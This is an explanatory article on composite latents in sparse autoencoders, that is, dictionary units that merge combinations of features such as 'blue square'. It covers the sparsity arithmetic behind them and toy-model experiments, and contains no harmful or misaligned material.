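# Composite latents: when sparse dictionaries encode combinations of features as single units

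## What is a composite latent?

A composite latent is a unit in a sparse autoencoder that responds to a combination of properties, such as "blue square", where a simpler description would use one unit for "blue" and another for "square". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers train an SAE on the internal activity of a network, usually a language model, and hope that each unit will respond to one simple property the network uses. A composite latent is a mistake only if the network itself represents blueness and squareness separately, which can be hard to determine.

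### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons. For each token (a word or piece of a word), that layer produces a vector of 512 numbers.

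Most neurons in language models stand for more than one thing, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In one model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A better guess is to look at directions in the space instead of single neurons. A *feature* is a property that the network represents or uses, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present:

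$$x = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The weights $x_i$ give the strength of each feature. The classic example is word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the step from features to vector must be a sum. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A network that gives every coloured shape its own direction is just as linear as one that adds a colour direction to a shape direction, so linearity alone doesn't determine whether "blue square" is one feature or two.

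A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and networks seem to hold far more features than that. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, so one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint noise. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. A network trained to store five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were common, but stored extra ones at overlapping angles when the features were rare.

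### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of many directions, one can try to work backwards from a large sample of activations to the directions. An SAE does this with a single hidden layer. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $f$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

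$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. The number of entries in $f$ is the *width* of the dictionary, and it usually far exceeds the length of $x$; Bricken and colleagues' widest dictionary had 131,072 entries for 512 neurons. Each entry is one *latent*. A latent has an encoder part, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction (one column of $W^{\text{dec}}$), which is added to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly the latent fires.

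Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. The usual measures of sparsity are L0, the number of active latents, and L1, the sum of their activation sizes. A code with two latents active at strengths 0.5 and 2 has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2.5. L0 is closer to what researchers want, but it gives no gradient to train on, so they often use L1 instead. An SAE could lower L1 without making the code sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the decoder directions at length one.

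The common variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and add an L1 penalty, which also shrinks the activations that remain. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations for each input and zero the others. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of $k$ activations per input across a whole batch during training, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold, below which it stays at zero, and penalise L0 directly with an approximate gradient.

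Neither term of the loss depends on what the network does next with the activation. Bricken and colleagues counted this as an advantage because they could then use downstream effects as an independent check. But it also means an SAE could describe the activations perfectly in units the network never uses.

For that reason, "feature" and "latent" need separate meanings. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) use "feature" for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a learned SAE direction that may or may not encode one. Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. Bricken and colleagues call the learned directions features, and *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an SAE feature as the activation of a single latent neuron. Under that definition, one can hardly ask whether a latent matches a feature.

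### Three colours and three shapes

The standard example comes from Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by a colour feature (red, green or blue) and a shape feature (circle, square or triangle), so that

$$x_{\text{blue square}} = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$$

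and likewise for the other eight objects. Leask and colleagues use the same case to compare two dictionaries.

| | Factored dictionary | Composite dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6: one per colour, one per shape | 9: one per coloured shape |
| Active for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Decoder directions used | $d_{\text{blue}}$ and $d_{\text{square}}$ | $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$, rescaled to length one |
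| Reconstruction | exact | exact |

Both dictionaries rebuild all nine objects without error, so the reconstruction term is the same for both. The sparsity term may well be lower for the nine-latent dictionary, because it needs only one active latent for each input. Leask and colleagues give this as the reason larger SAEs learn compositions, though the size of the reduction depends on which measure of sparsity the loss uses. Width also matters, since an SAE with six latents cannot give each of the nine combinations its own latent.

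### Local and compositional codes

The choice between six units and nine predates SAEs. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) discusses it using four codes for coloured shapes. Thorpe published these codes in 1989 to illustrate the neuroscience question of whether a single neuron or a pattern across many neurons stands for a thing. Thorpe arranged the codes on a line from "local" to "distributed". In Olah's view, they differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition.

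A local code has one neuron for each pair of a colour and a shape. This can take many neurons, but it lets the code represent a red circle beside a blue square without confusing which colour goes with which shape. A later neuron can also use a weighted sum to select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. No weighted sum can do this with separate neurons for colours and shapes. The two wanted objects together have the same four properties as the two unwanted ones, so each pair has the same total score, and no threshold can have both wanted objects above it and both unwanted ones below.

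The compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. It needs fewer neurons than the local code, and it generalises. Suppose a later layer has to learn something that holds for all blue things, and the training data include blue circles and blue triangles but no blue squares. In the compositional code, the layer can learn this through the outgoing weights of the "blue" neuron, which is also active for blue squares. In the local code, the "blue square" neuron has its own outgoing weights, and training on the other blue objects doesn't change them.

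Hinton (1986) listed automatic generalisation to novel situations as an advantage of distributed representations. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, attribute this to re-use. Each parameter serves many inputs that are not near neighbours, so what a system learns about one factor carries over to many settings of the others. They also point out that a one-hot code, in which exactly one unit is on at a time, needs on the order of $N$ parameters to distinguish $N$ regions of the input space, whereas a sparse code with the same number of parameters and $k$ active units can distinguish up to the order of $2^k$ regions. The chapter *Representation Learning* in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville gives the example of a generative model of faces with one direction for gender and another for glasses. Such a model can learn about glasses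 without examples of every combination of the other facial attributes, so it can handle combinations missing from its training data.

Thorpe's other two codes use superposition. The densest uses four neurons for all the coloured shapes, since four bits can label sixteen objects, and it again represents each colour-shape pair as a unit. The remaining code keeps colours and shapes separate but spreads each over several neurons, so that neurons A and B together mean "green" while D and E together mean "square". This is roughly the picture that motivates SAEs, in which features combine freely and are stored in superposition. A good dictionary would recover "green" and "square" from this code, whereas a dictionary of composites would replace it with a local code of one unit per pair and lose the structure that let the network generalise.

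Olah also warns about linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to test for a property. A probe for "red" would succeed on a purely local code by adding up all the neurons for red things, even though that code has no "red" feature. The same caution applies to dictionaries. One can read "blue" off nine composite latents by adding three of them, but that does not make any of the three a latent for blue. A latent for "blue square" also does not show that the network has a feature for blue squares.

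### Composite, atomic, and some neighbouring terms

A latent is *composite* if it fires for a combination of features and its decoder direction is roughly the sum of theirs. A *factored* dictionary has one latent per separate feature, so a combination activates several. The definition includes the decoder condition because ordinary language is a poor guide to what is compound. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and we can't tell from the word itself. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the term "feature composition" for much the same thing, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "composite features".

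*Atomic* is the opposite of composite, and it has two meanings that are easily confused. A latent is atomic in geometry if its decoder direction is not close to a sum of a few simpler directions. The limit to a few matters because any vector is a sum of others if enough are allowed. A latent is atomic in computation if the network uses what it represents as a unit and never uses the parts separately. A latent can be atomic in one sense but not the other. For example, its direction might be the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, even though a later neuron responds only to blue squares.

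Three better-known complaints about the units of networks and dictionaries resemble composition:

- A polysemantic unit responds to several *unrelated* things, any one of which will set it off, whereas a composite latent needs its parts to occur together.
- In feature splitting, one latent gives way to several narrower ones as width grows, as when "punctuation" becomes separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, whereas a composite joins two features that each had a latent of their own.
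- In absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does, for instance a "female names" latent that stays silent on "Lily", whereas composition needs no such hierarchy, since a square can be any colour.

The categories in this list can overlap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the replacement of a broad unit by narrower ones that cover the same cases without overlapping. A "blue" latent that turns into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" meets that definition, but "blue square" is equally a fragment of "square", so it has two parents. Its decoder direction also differs from that of "blue", whereas in the formal model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), the narrower latents all keep the parent's decoder direction and only divide up the inputs.

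The model of absorption in the same paper comes closer still to composition. Let a specific feature always bring a general one with it, in a fixed ratio $c$. Where both are present, their joint contribution is

$$h_{\text{gen}}\, d_{\text{gen}} + h_{\text{sp}}\, d_{\text{sp}} = h_{\text{sp}}\,(c\, d_{\text{gen}} + d_{\text{sp}})$$

and one latent along $c\, d_{\text{gen}} + d_{\text{sp}}$ can do the work of two. Geometrically that latent is a composite. What marks the case as absorption is the hole it leaves in the general latent, which goes on firing everywhere else.

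Latents can also merge because the dictionary is too narrow. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes "hedging", in which a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error. Whatever caused the merger, calling it an error requires specifying what the dictionary should have recovered, as the review points out. The data do not always determine this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

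### The hope for canonical units

Bricken and colleagues wrote of a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex directions can be built, but they left open whether networks really consist of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Leask and colleagues describe the stronger hope as a *canonical* set of units, one that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not divide into smaller ones). With such a set, an account of a network could start from a fixed list of parts, much as chemistry starts from the elements.

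Composite latents conflict directly with atomicity. They also threaten uniqueness, because a dictionary of six latents and one of nine can describe the same activations equally well, and which one a researcher gets may depend on the width they happened to choose. They affect completeness the least, though perhaps only for combinations that occurred in the training data.

Composite latents also make a dictionary harder to study in practice. Olah argues that networks are intelligible only because of composition, which lets people study a manageable number of parts instead of an exponential number of combinations. Four attributes with three values each need 12 latents in a factored dictionary and 81 in a fully composite one; for ten attributes, the numbers are 30 and 59,049. In the composite dictionary, "blue square" and "blue circle" are separate entries, with nothing to connect them until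 someone compares their decoder directions.

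## When does a combined latent cost less than separate ones?

Training pushes an SAE towards a lower loss, so we can estimate when composite latents will appear by comparing the loss of a dictionary that has them with the loss of one that has separate latents. For simplicity, the decoder here has no bias and, to begin with, the encoder can produce any code. Gradient descent may not find the dictionary with the lowest loss.

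### Two features in a fixed ratio

Suppose an activation contains two features whose directions $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length one. If the features have sizes $a$ and $b$, the activation is

$$x = a\,u + b\,v$$

A factored dictionary reconstructs $x$ with one latent along $u$ and another along $v$. If the ratio of $a$ to $b$ is the same whenever the features occur together, a composite latent can point along $x$. Both codes then reconstruct $x$ perfectly, and their losses differ only in the sparsity term.

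| | Factored code | Composite code |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | $a+b$ | $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ |
| L1 when $a=b=1$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| L1 when $a=1$, $b=0.1$ | 1.1 | 1.005 |

By Pythagoras's theorem, the composite's L1 penalty is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle, while the factored code's is the sum of the other two sides, so the composite always has the smaller penalty. Using the composite reduces L0 by one even if $b$ is tiny, but it barely reduces L1 when one feature is much weaker than the other. With $k$ features of size one, L0 falls from $k$ to 1 and L1 from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$.

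In superposition, feature directions are not quite perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$ is $c$, a composite of two features of size one has an L1 penalty of $\sqrt{2+2c}$. The penalty is 1.61 for $c=0.3$ and 1.18 for $c=-0.3$, so merging reduces it more when the features point slightly away from each other.

### When the ratio varies

A composite latent has a single decoder direction, so it can match only one ratio. Take the direction halfway between the two features, $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. The best it can do for $x$ is to fire at strength $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves a squared error of

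$$a^2 + b^2 - \frac{(a+b)^2}{2} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the composite has an error of 0.125 and reduces the L1 norm from 1.5 to 1.06, a difference of 0.44. It therefore has the lower loss only if $0.44\lambda$ exceeds 0.125, which requires an L1 weight $\lambda$ above about 0.28. This calculation ignores the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Shrinkage lowers the loss more for the factored code, which has two activations to shrink, so including it raises the threshold to about 0.36.

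The threshold depends heavily on how far the ratio strays. Again ignoring shrinkage, it is

$$\lambda > 1.71\,\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

which for $a=1$ and $b=0.9$ is only 0.009. Under L0, the composite saves exactly one latent, so the threshold equals the error itself, or 0.125 in the first example.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, do similar accounting under L0 for families of concepts, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, the direction of each child concept is a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of its own, of length $\alpha$. When $k$ children are active, giving each its own latent costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error. A single latent along the parent direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is at least as cheap when

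$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. This kind of merger discards whatever distinguishes the children, unlike a composite of two features in a fixed ratio, which discards nothing. Either merger lowers the total loss when it reduces the sparsity penalty by more than it increases the error.

A composite can also avoid the error if another latent supplies what it leaves out. For $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, a composite at strength 0.71 supplies all of $v$ and half of $u$, and the latent for $u$ supplies the rest at strength 0.5. The reconstruction is exact and the L1 norm is 1.21 instead of 1.5, so this code has a lower loss than the factored one at any positive L1 weight. Under an L0 penalty the two codes tie, since each uses two active latents.

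*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports much the same pattern in a toy SAE. One feature never occurred without a second, whose size varied. When both features had size one, a composite latent fired at 1.27 and another latent added a correction of 0.22, for a total of 1.49 instead of 2 with separate latents. A varying ratio therefore does less to prevent composites under L1 than the threshold of 0.28 suggests.

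### A common pair against a rare feature

The discussion so far has ignored that an SAE has a limited number of latents, so a composite may take a place that another feature could have had. In the LessWrong essay *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till (2024) considers a network with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly the same proportions each time. Feature 3 is much rarer. Ideally, each feature would get its own latent, but the SAE may reach a lower loss with one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, which leaves none for feature 3.

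To put numbers on this, let the pair occur in 20% of inputs, let every feature have size one, and set the L1 weight to 0.1. The composite saves $2 - 1.41 = 0.59$ of L1 each time the pair occurs, which lowers the average loss by

$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.59 \approx 0.0117$$

This reduction in loss must be weighed against the error from losing feature 3. Each time the feature occurs, it adds a squared error of 1 if it has no latent, but only a sparsity penalty of 0.1 if it has one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses the same calculation to show that a latent for a feature of frequency $p$ lowers the expected loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, which here is $0.9p$. Dropping feature 3 therefore lowers the total loss if its frequency is below about 1.3%. An L0 penalty of the same weight would raise that cutoff to 2.2%,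 and an L1 weight of 0.01 would lower it to about 0.12%.

At an L1 weight of 0.1, then, a latent for a single feature is worth about 15 times as much per occurrence as a composite for a pair. Composites of rare, unrelated features are therefore worth little. Two independent features that each occur in 5% of inputs occur together in 0.25%, so their composite is worth no more than a latent for a single feature that occurs in 0.016%. Combinations of colour and shape can be much more common. Every object has one colour and one shape, so if all nine combinations are equally common, each occurs in 11% of inputs.

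Lowering the L1 weight would weaken the incentive to combine features, but Till doubts that any setting is ideal, since the penalty also stops the SAE from spreading features over arbitrary directions. Till instead proposes an extra penalty on overlapping decoder directions.

### What the encoder must compute

The saving disappears if the single-feature latents go on firing when the pair occurs. As Till points out, the encoder needs inhibitory (negative) weights to silence them. Let $x_u$ and $x_v$ be the amounts of $u$ and $v$ in the activation, each of them either 0 or 1. A commenter on the essay gave encoder directions that do the job. With strengths adjusted for decoder directions of length one, the three latents are

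$$z_u = \text{ReLU}(x_u - x_v), \quad z_v = \text{ReLU}(x_v - x_u), \quad z_{uv} = \sqrt{2}\,\text{ReLU}(x_u + x_v - 1)$$

If $u$ occurs alone, only $z_u$ is positive. The bias of $-1$ keeps the composite from firing on a single feature. If both features occur, they cancel in $z_u$ and $z_v$, and only the composite fires. The latent whose decoder direction is exactly $u$ therefore fires only when $u$ occurs without $v$.

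This encoder works for features of one size. A pair at half strength, with $x_u = x_v = 0.5$, activates none of the three latents, and $u$ alone at size 2 wrongly activates the composite. Changing the weights of a ReLU encoder can't fix this. To rebuild the pair at every strength, a composite working alone must fire in exact proportion to that strength, which rules out a bias. But without a bias, the composite's input from the pair is the sum of its inputs from the two parts, so if neither part alone gives a positive input, the pair doesn't either. The pair therefore needs a fairly steady overall strength as well as a stable ratio.

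JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are less strict. A JumpReLU latent outputs its full input once that input exceeds a threshold, so it can separate pairs from single features as long as feature strengths vary by less than a factor of two. In a TopK SAE with $k=1$, the composite latent can score highest when both features are present, and each single-feature latent can score highest when only its own feature is present, whatever the strength.

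The encoder's task is also easier if $v$ never occurs without $u$, as the word "short" never occurs without the property "starts with S". The composite can then read $v$ alone, with no bias. Nor does the dictionary need a third latent, since it never has to represent $v$ by itself. Chanin and colleagues proved that an L1 penalty favours merging in this case. Their proof uses a number $\delta$ that runs from 0, for separate latents, to 1, for full absorption. The encoder of the general latent subtracts $\delta$ times the specific feature, while the decoder of the specific latent adds $\delta$ times the general one. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the expected L1 cost is

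$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the frequency of the two features together and $p_{10}$ that of the general feature alone. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. The proof lets the decoder direction of the composite grow longer than one, which is why the pair ends up costing 1 instead of 1.41. If the direction keeps its length of one, the cost still falls at every step.

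### Sums, products and spare width

A factored dictionary needs one latent for each value of each feature ($3+3$ for the coloured shapes), while a composite one needs a latent for each combination of values ($3\times3$). An SAE can also learn a mixture of the two kinds. Suppose the nine objects of Leask and colleagues are equally common, the dictionary may contain any of the six separate directions and the nine combined ones, and reconstruction must be exact. The sparsest choices are then as follows.

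| Width | Latents | Inputs with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | three colours, three shapes | none |
| 7 | the same six and one composite, such as "blue square" | 1 in 9 |
| 8 | "red", "green", three shapes, three blue composites | 1 in 3 |
| 9 | nine composites | all |

At width 8, the three blue composites cover every blue object, so a latent for "blue" would never fire and its slot can encode something else. Till predicted that a feature would need no latent of its own once composites covered every combination in which it occurs. Adding one more latent makes all the separate ones redundant. A small increase in width could therefore replace a fully or mostly factored dictionary with one that contains no separate features.

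Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) reach a similar count in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, but by asking how a network might bind features together. They note that one mechanism based on products would turn $m$ features into $m^2$ potential feature vectors. These combinations would be part of the network's own representation rather than a result of a sparsity penalty. Many would also be hard to find because they are rare. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an SAE to learn, while "inspiring architecture" is not.

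One reply to Till's argument is to add latents until the rare features also have their own. With three features and a fixed ratio between features 1 and 2, a fourth latent is enough. If the ratio varies, the extra latents may become more composites, each for a different ratio, and feature 3 may still not have its own latent.

Michaud and colleagues studied a related problem for features that take up several dimensions, such as points on a circle. Their SAEs kept lowering the loss by covering the circle with more and narrower latents, and the gains stopped only after dozens of latents. They then simulated a dictionary in which another latent for the most common feature always lowered the loss, while every other feature needed only one. When the gain from each extra latent shrank slowly enough, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

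But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension, probably because an encoder bias that picks out a narrow arc at one distance picks out one of a different width at another. Michaud and colleagues consider the varying case more realistic, though they leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way. Their result makes endless families of near-identical composites less likely than Till feared, but it gives less reason to doubt that an SAE would learn a single composite for each common pair.

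### Counting bits

L0 and L1 measure the code for each input but not the size of the dictionary. A 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, suggested counting both by defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but the sparser codes it allows take less, so the total may be smallest at an intermediate dictionary size.

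Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, developed this idea for SAEs using minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to send. The message for a set of activations contains the decoder, sent once, and the active latents and their strengths for each input. Among SAEs that are accurate enough, the best is the one with the shortest total message.

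For coloured shapes with independent, equally common attributes, the code for each input has the same length whether the latents are composite or separate. Naming one of three colours takes $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits and naming one of three shapes takes the same, for a total of 3.17. Naming one of nine composites also takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. The composite code has half the L0 but contains just as much information, because picking one latent out of nine takes more bits than picking one out of three. The composite message is longer only because its decoder has nine directions instead of six. The message includes the decoder only once, so the decoder's share of the total shrinks as the data grow.

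Combining attributes can save bits when they are correlated. Suppose each colour appears with its own usual shape 80% of the time and with each of the other two shapes 10% of the time. A code for whole objects can give the common ones shorter codewords and average 2.51 bits, while separate codes for colour and shape still need 3.17. The difference of 0.66 bits is the mutual information between the attributes, or how much information one gives about the other. A factored dictionary could save the same number of bits if its code for shape depended on the colour. However, Ayonrinde and colleagues want people to be able to understand each latent without looking at the others, so they count the bits for each latent separately.

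They apply this rule to two yes-or-no features, A and B. The factored dictionary has one latent for each feature, and the alternative has three latents: A without B, B without A, and both. The three-latent dictionary always has a lower L0, by exactly the frequency with which A and B occur together, but its description is not always shorter. If A and B are independent and each occurs in 20% of inputs, their formula gives 1.44 bits per input for the two latents and 1.51 for the three. At that frequency, the three latents give a shorter description only when the correlation between A and B exceeds about 0.29.

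However, minimising description length does not always prevent composite latents. For the coloured shapes, the same latent-by-latent rule gives 5.51 bits for the factored dictionary and 4.53 for the composite one, even though the attributes are independent. Coding each latent separately ignores the constraint that an object has exactly one colour, so it uses bits to rule out red and green even after specifying blue. Whether separate or combined latents give the shorter description therefore depends on the code as well as the data.

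### A latent for every data point

If width were unlimited, the sparsest dictionary would have one latent for every activation in the data. A commenter on Till's essay described this limit, in which reconstruction is perfect and both L0 and L1 are as low as they can be. L1 is minimal because of the triangle inequality: when decoder directions have length one, the latent strengths in an exact code of an activation $x$ must add up to at least the length of $x$, and a single latent along $x$ reaches that minimum. For example, an activation made of 25 perpendicular features of size one has length 5, so its L1 would be 25 in a dictionary with a separate latent for each feature and 5 in this one. But a dictionary with one latent per activation would explain nothing, because it discards all the structure that the data points share.

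Till replied that an ordinary SAE could not fully reach this limit. Its encoder has one layer, so each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If all activations had the same length, they would lie on a sphere, and a flat boundary could cut off a small cap around any one of them. But it can't isolate a shorter activation surrounded by others. The number of latents would also have to grow exponentially with the number of features that can combine.

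Description length gives a reason to stop well before the limit. Ayonrinde and colleagues put a rough upper bound on the bits per input at

$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the width and $B$ is the number of bits for each activation strength. For an SAE on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this is 1,405 bits per token. A dictionary with a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, but specifying the active latent takes 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give this total as 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999 where their formula calls for 7 plus 1,999. The ordinary SAE has the shorter description either way, although it also has the advantage of being allowed some error.

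A less extreme version of the same pattern appeared in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with equal reconstruction error, the widest and sparsest dictionary had latents that looked like whole digits from the training data, while the narrowest had latents for small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description fell in between, with latents for pen strokes that several digits could share.

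### Where composites should appear

The saving from a composite latent is proportional to how often its features occur together, so frequent pairs should merge first. Independent features also occur together often if both are common, but correlation makes them do so more often. The sizes of the features should also be stable. If their ratio varies, the composite causes errors or requires another latent to correct them. If their overall strength varies, the composite is hard for a ReLU encoder to detect.

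Spare width should also favour composites, because when width is limited, a latent for a new feature is usually more useful than one for a pair. Features that form a hierarchy should be an exception, since they can merge without an additional latent. Strong sparsity pressure should favour composites too, whether it comes from a large $\lambda$ in SAEs with a penalty or a small $k$ in a TopK SAE. In a TopK SAE, as Bolik and colleagues note, each extra latent that fires forces another to switch off, and a composite frees a place. Researchers can vary all four conditions in toy models whose true features they know.

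## Do autoencoders learn combinations when the true features are known?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so it is hard to prove that an SAE has missed them. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features and can check the latents against them. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used such a model to test the argument of Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, published three weeks earlier. Most of the SAEs learned combinations. Commenters then asked whether the features used to generate the data were still, in any useful sense, the features of the activations the SAEs were trained on.

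### Two colours and two shapes

Each input in the experiment consists of four numbers, one per feature. To match the running example, we call the features blue, red, square and circle (in the post, they are $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$). Every input has exactly one colour and one shape. Each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the inputs, so each feature occurs in half of them. A feature that is present has a size drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one dataset, the colour and shape of an input always have the same size (matched sizes), while in the other their sizes are independent.

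A small network, like those Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, learns to compress the four numbers into two and then reconstruct all four. It stores blue and red in opposite directions along one axis, and square and circle in opposite directions along a perpendicular one. This works because blue and red never occur together, so they never cancel. Anders and colleagues were a little surprised to see any superposition, because features that occur in half of the inputs are not rare.

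The activations are therefore points in a plane. If blue points right and square points up, a blue square with color size 0.8 and shape size 0.3 lies at $(0.8, 0.3)$, and a red circle with the same sizes lies at $(-0.8, -0.3)$.

Anders and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on these points, using an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one. They tried five learning rates and five L1 weights between 0.01 and 1, and trained five SAEs for each setting. A factored dictionary would have its latents along the axes (right, left, up and down), while a composite one would have them along the four diagonals.

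### What the SAEs learned

With matched sizes, the SAEs strongly tended to learn directions off the axes. In the setting the post shows in most detail, only one of the five SAEs had any latent along a true feature. No learning rate or L1 weight reliably fixed this.

When the sizes were independent, the SAEs learned the combinations more cleanly than before, with latents almost exactly on the diagonals in nearly every setting, even though a latent with a fixed direction can match only one ratio of colour to shape. At high learning rates and low L1 weights, a few runs found separate features, but other runs in the same settings found the diagonals and reached a lower loss. This suggests that the loss itself favoured the diagonals and that training did not reach them just by chance.

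One objection to both datasets is that colours and shapes always come in pairs, so perhaps the pairs are the natural units. Anders and colleagues therefore made a version in which 75% of inputs had a colour or a shape but not both. Each lone feature made up 18.75% of the inputs and each combination only 6.25%. The results were mixed. The SAE with the lowest loss now found the true features in more of the settings, whereas with paired inputs it never had, but many SAEs still learned combinations, and neither the learning rate nor the L1 weight predicted which would. (An extra penalty on similar decoder directions, which Till had proposed, didn't help in this toy model.)

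### Chan's objection

In the comments, Lawrence Chan argued that the SAEs had found the data's own axes, which were rotated 45 degrees from the ones the post treated as natural.

This is hard to dispute for matched sizes. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of every activation have the same magnitude, so all the points lie on the two diagonals. Four mutually exclusive features stored along the diagonals would have produced the same points. An SAE that puts one latent on each arm of this cross describes its data perfectly, with one active latent per input, and nothing in the data favours "blue" over "blue square". The post had called this setup contrived. In reply to Chan, Anders agreed that the true features of the dataset were not the ones he had intended, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features. He wished he had gone straight to independent sizes.

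There the points fill a whole square. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so the variance is $1/3$ in every direction. Principal component analysis looks for the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, so here it does not favor any direction. Chan's statement that the principal components are again the diagonals is therefore not quite right.

Chan's second argument doesn't need principal components. The L1 penalty increases with activation size, and latents along the diagonals can reconstruct the points with smaller activations than latents along the axes. Chan calculated this for matched sizes, where the diagonals reduce L1 by a factor of $\sqrt2$, the same reduction as for any two perpendicular features of equal size. For independent sizes, Chan said only that the situation was similar.

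### How much cheaper are the diagonals?

The following calculation is in neither the post nor its comments. Take a blue square whose colour has size $a$ and whose shape has size $b$. Latents along the axes rebuild it with strengths $a$ and $b$, so the L1 norm is $a+b$. With latents along the diagonals, the "blue square" latent fires at $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. Unless $a$ and $b$ are equal, a second latent has to correct the ratio, namely "blue circle" if the colour is stronger and "red square" if the shape is. The total is

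$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} + \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$$

The larger of two independent sizes averages $2/3$, so the diagonal code has a mean L1 of 0.943, against 1 for the axis code. Both codes reconstruct every point exactly, and an ordinary ReLU encoder can compute either without a bias. If four perpendicular latents rotate together from the axes to the diagonals, their mean L1 starts at its highest value and falls steadily. So the SAEs that learned the diagonals were correctly minimizing the loss.

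But the reduction is only 6%, and none of it comes from using fewer latents, since both codes have an L0 of 2 on practically every input. With independent sizes, the SAE has rotated its directions without merging anything, whereas Till's argument was about merging. The latents are also odd composites. The decoder direction of the "blue square" latent is the sum of the two features, but the latent fires for half of the blue circles (those in which blue is stronger than circle) and half of the red squares, as well as for every blue square.

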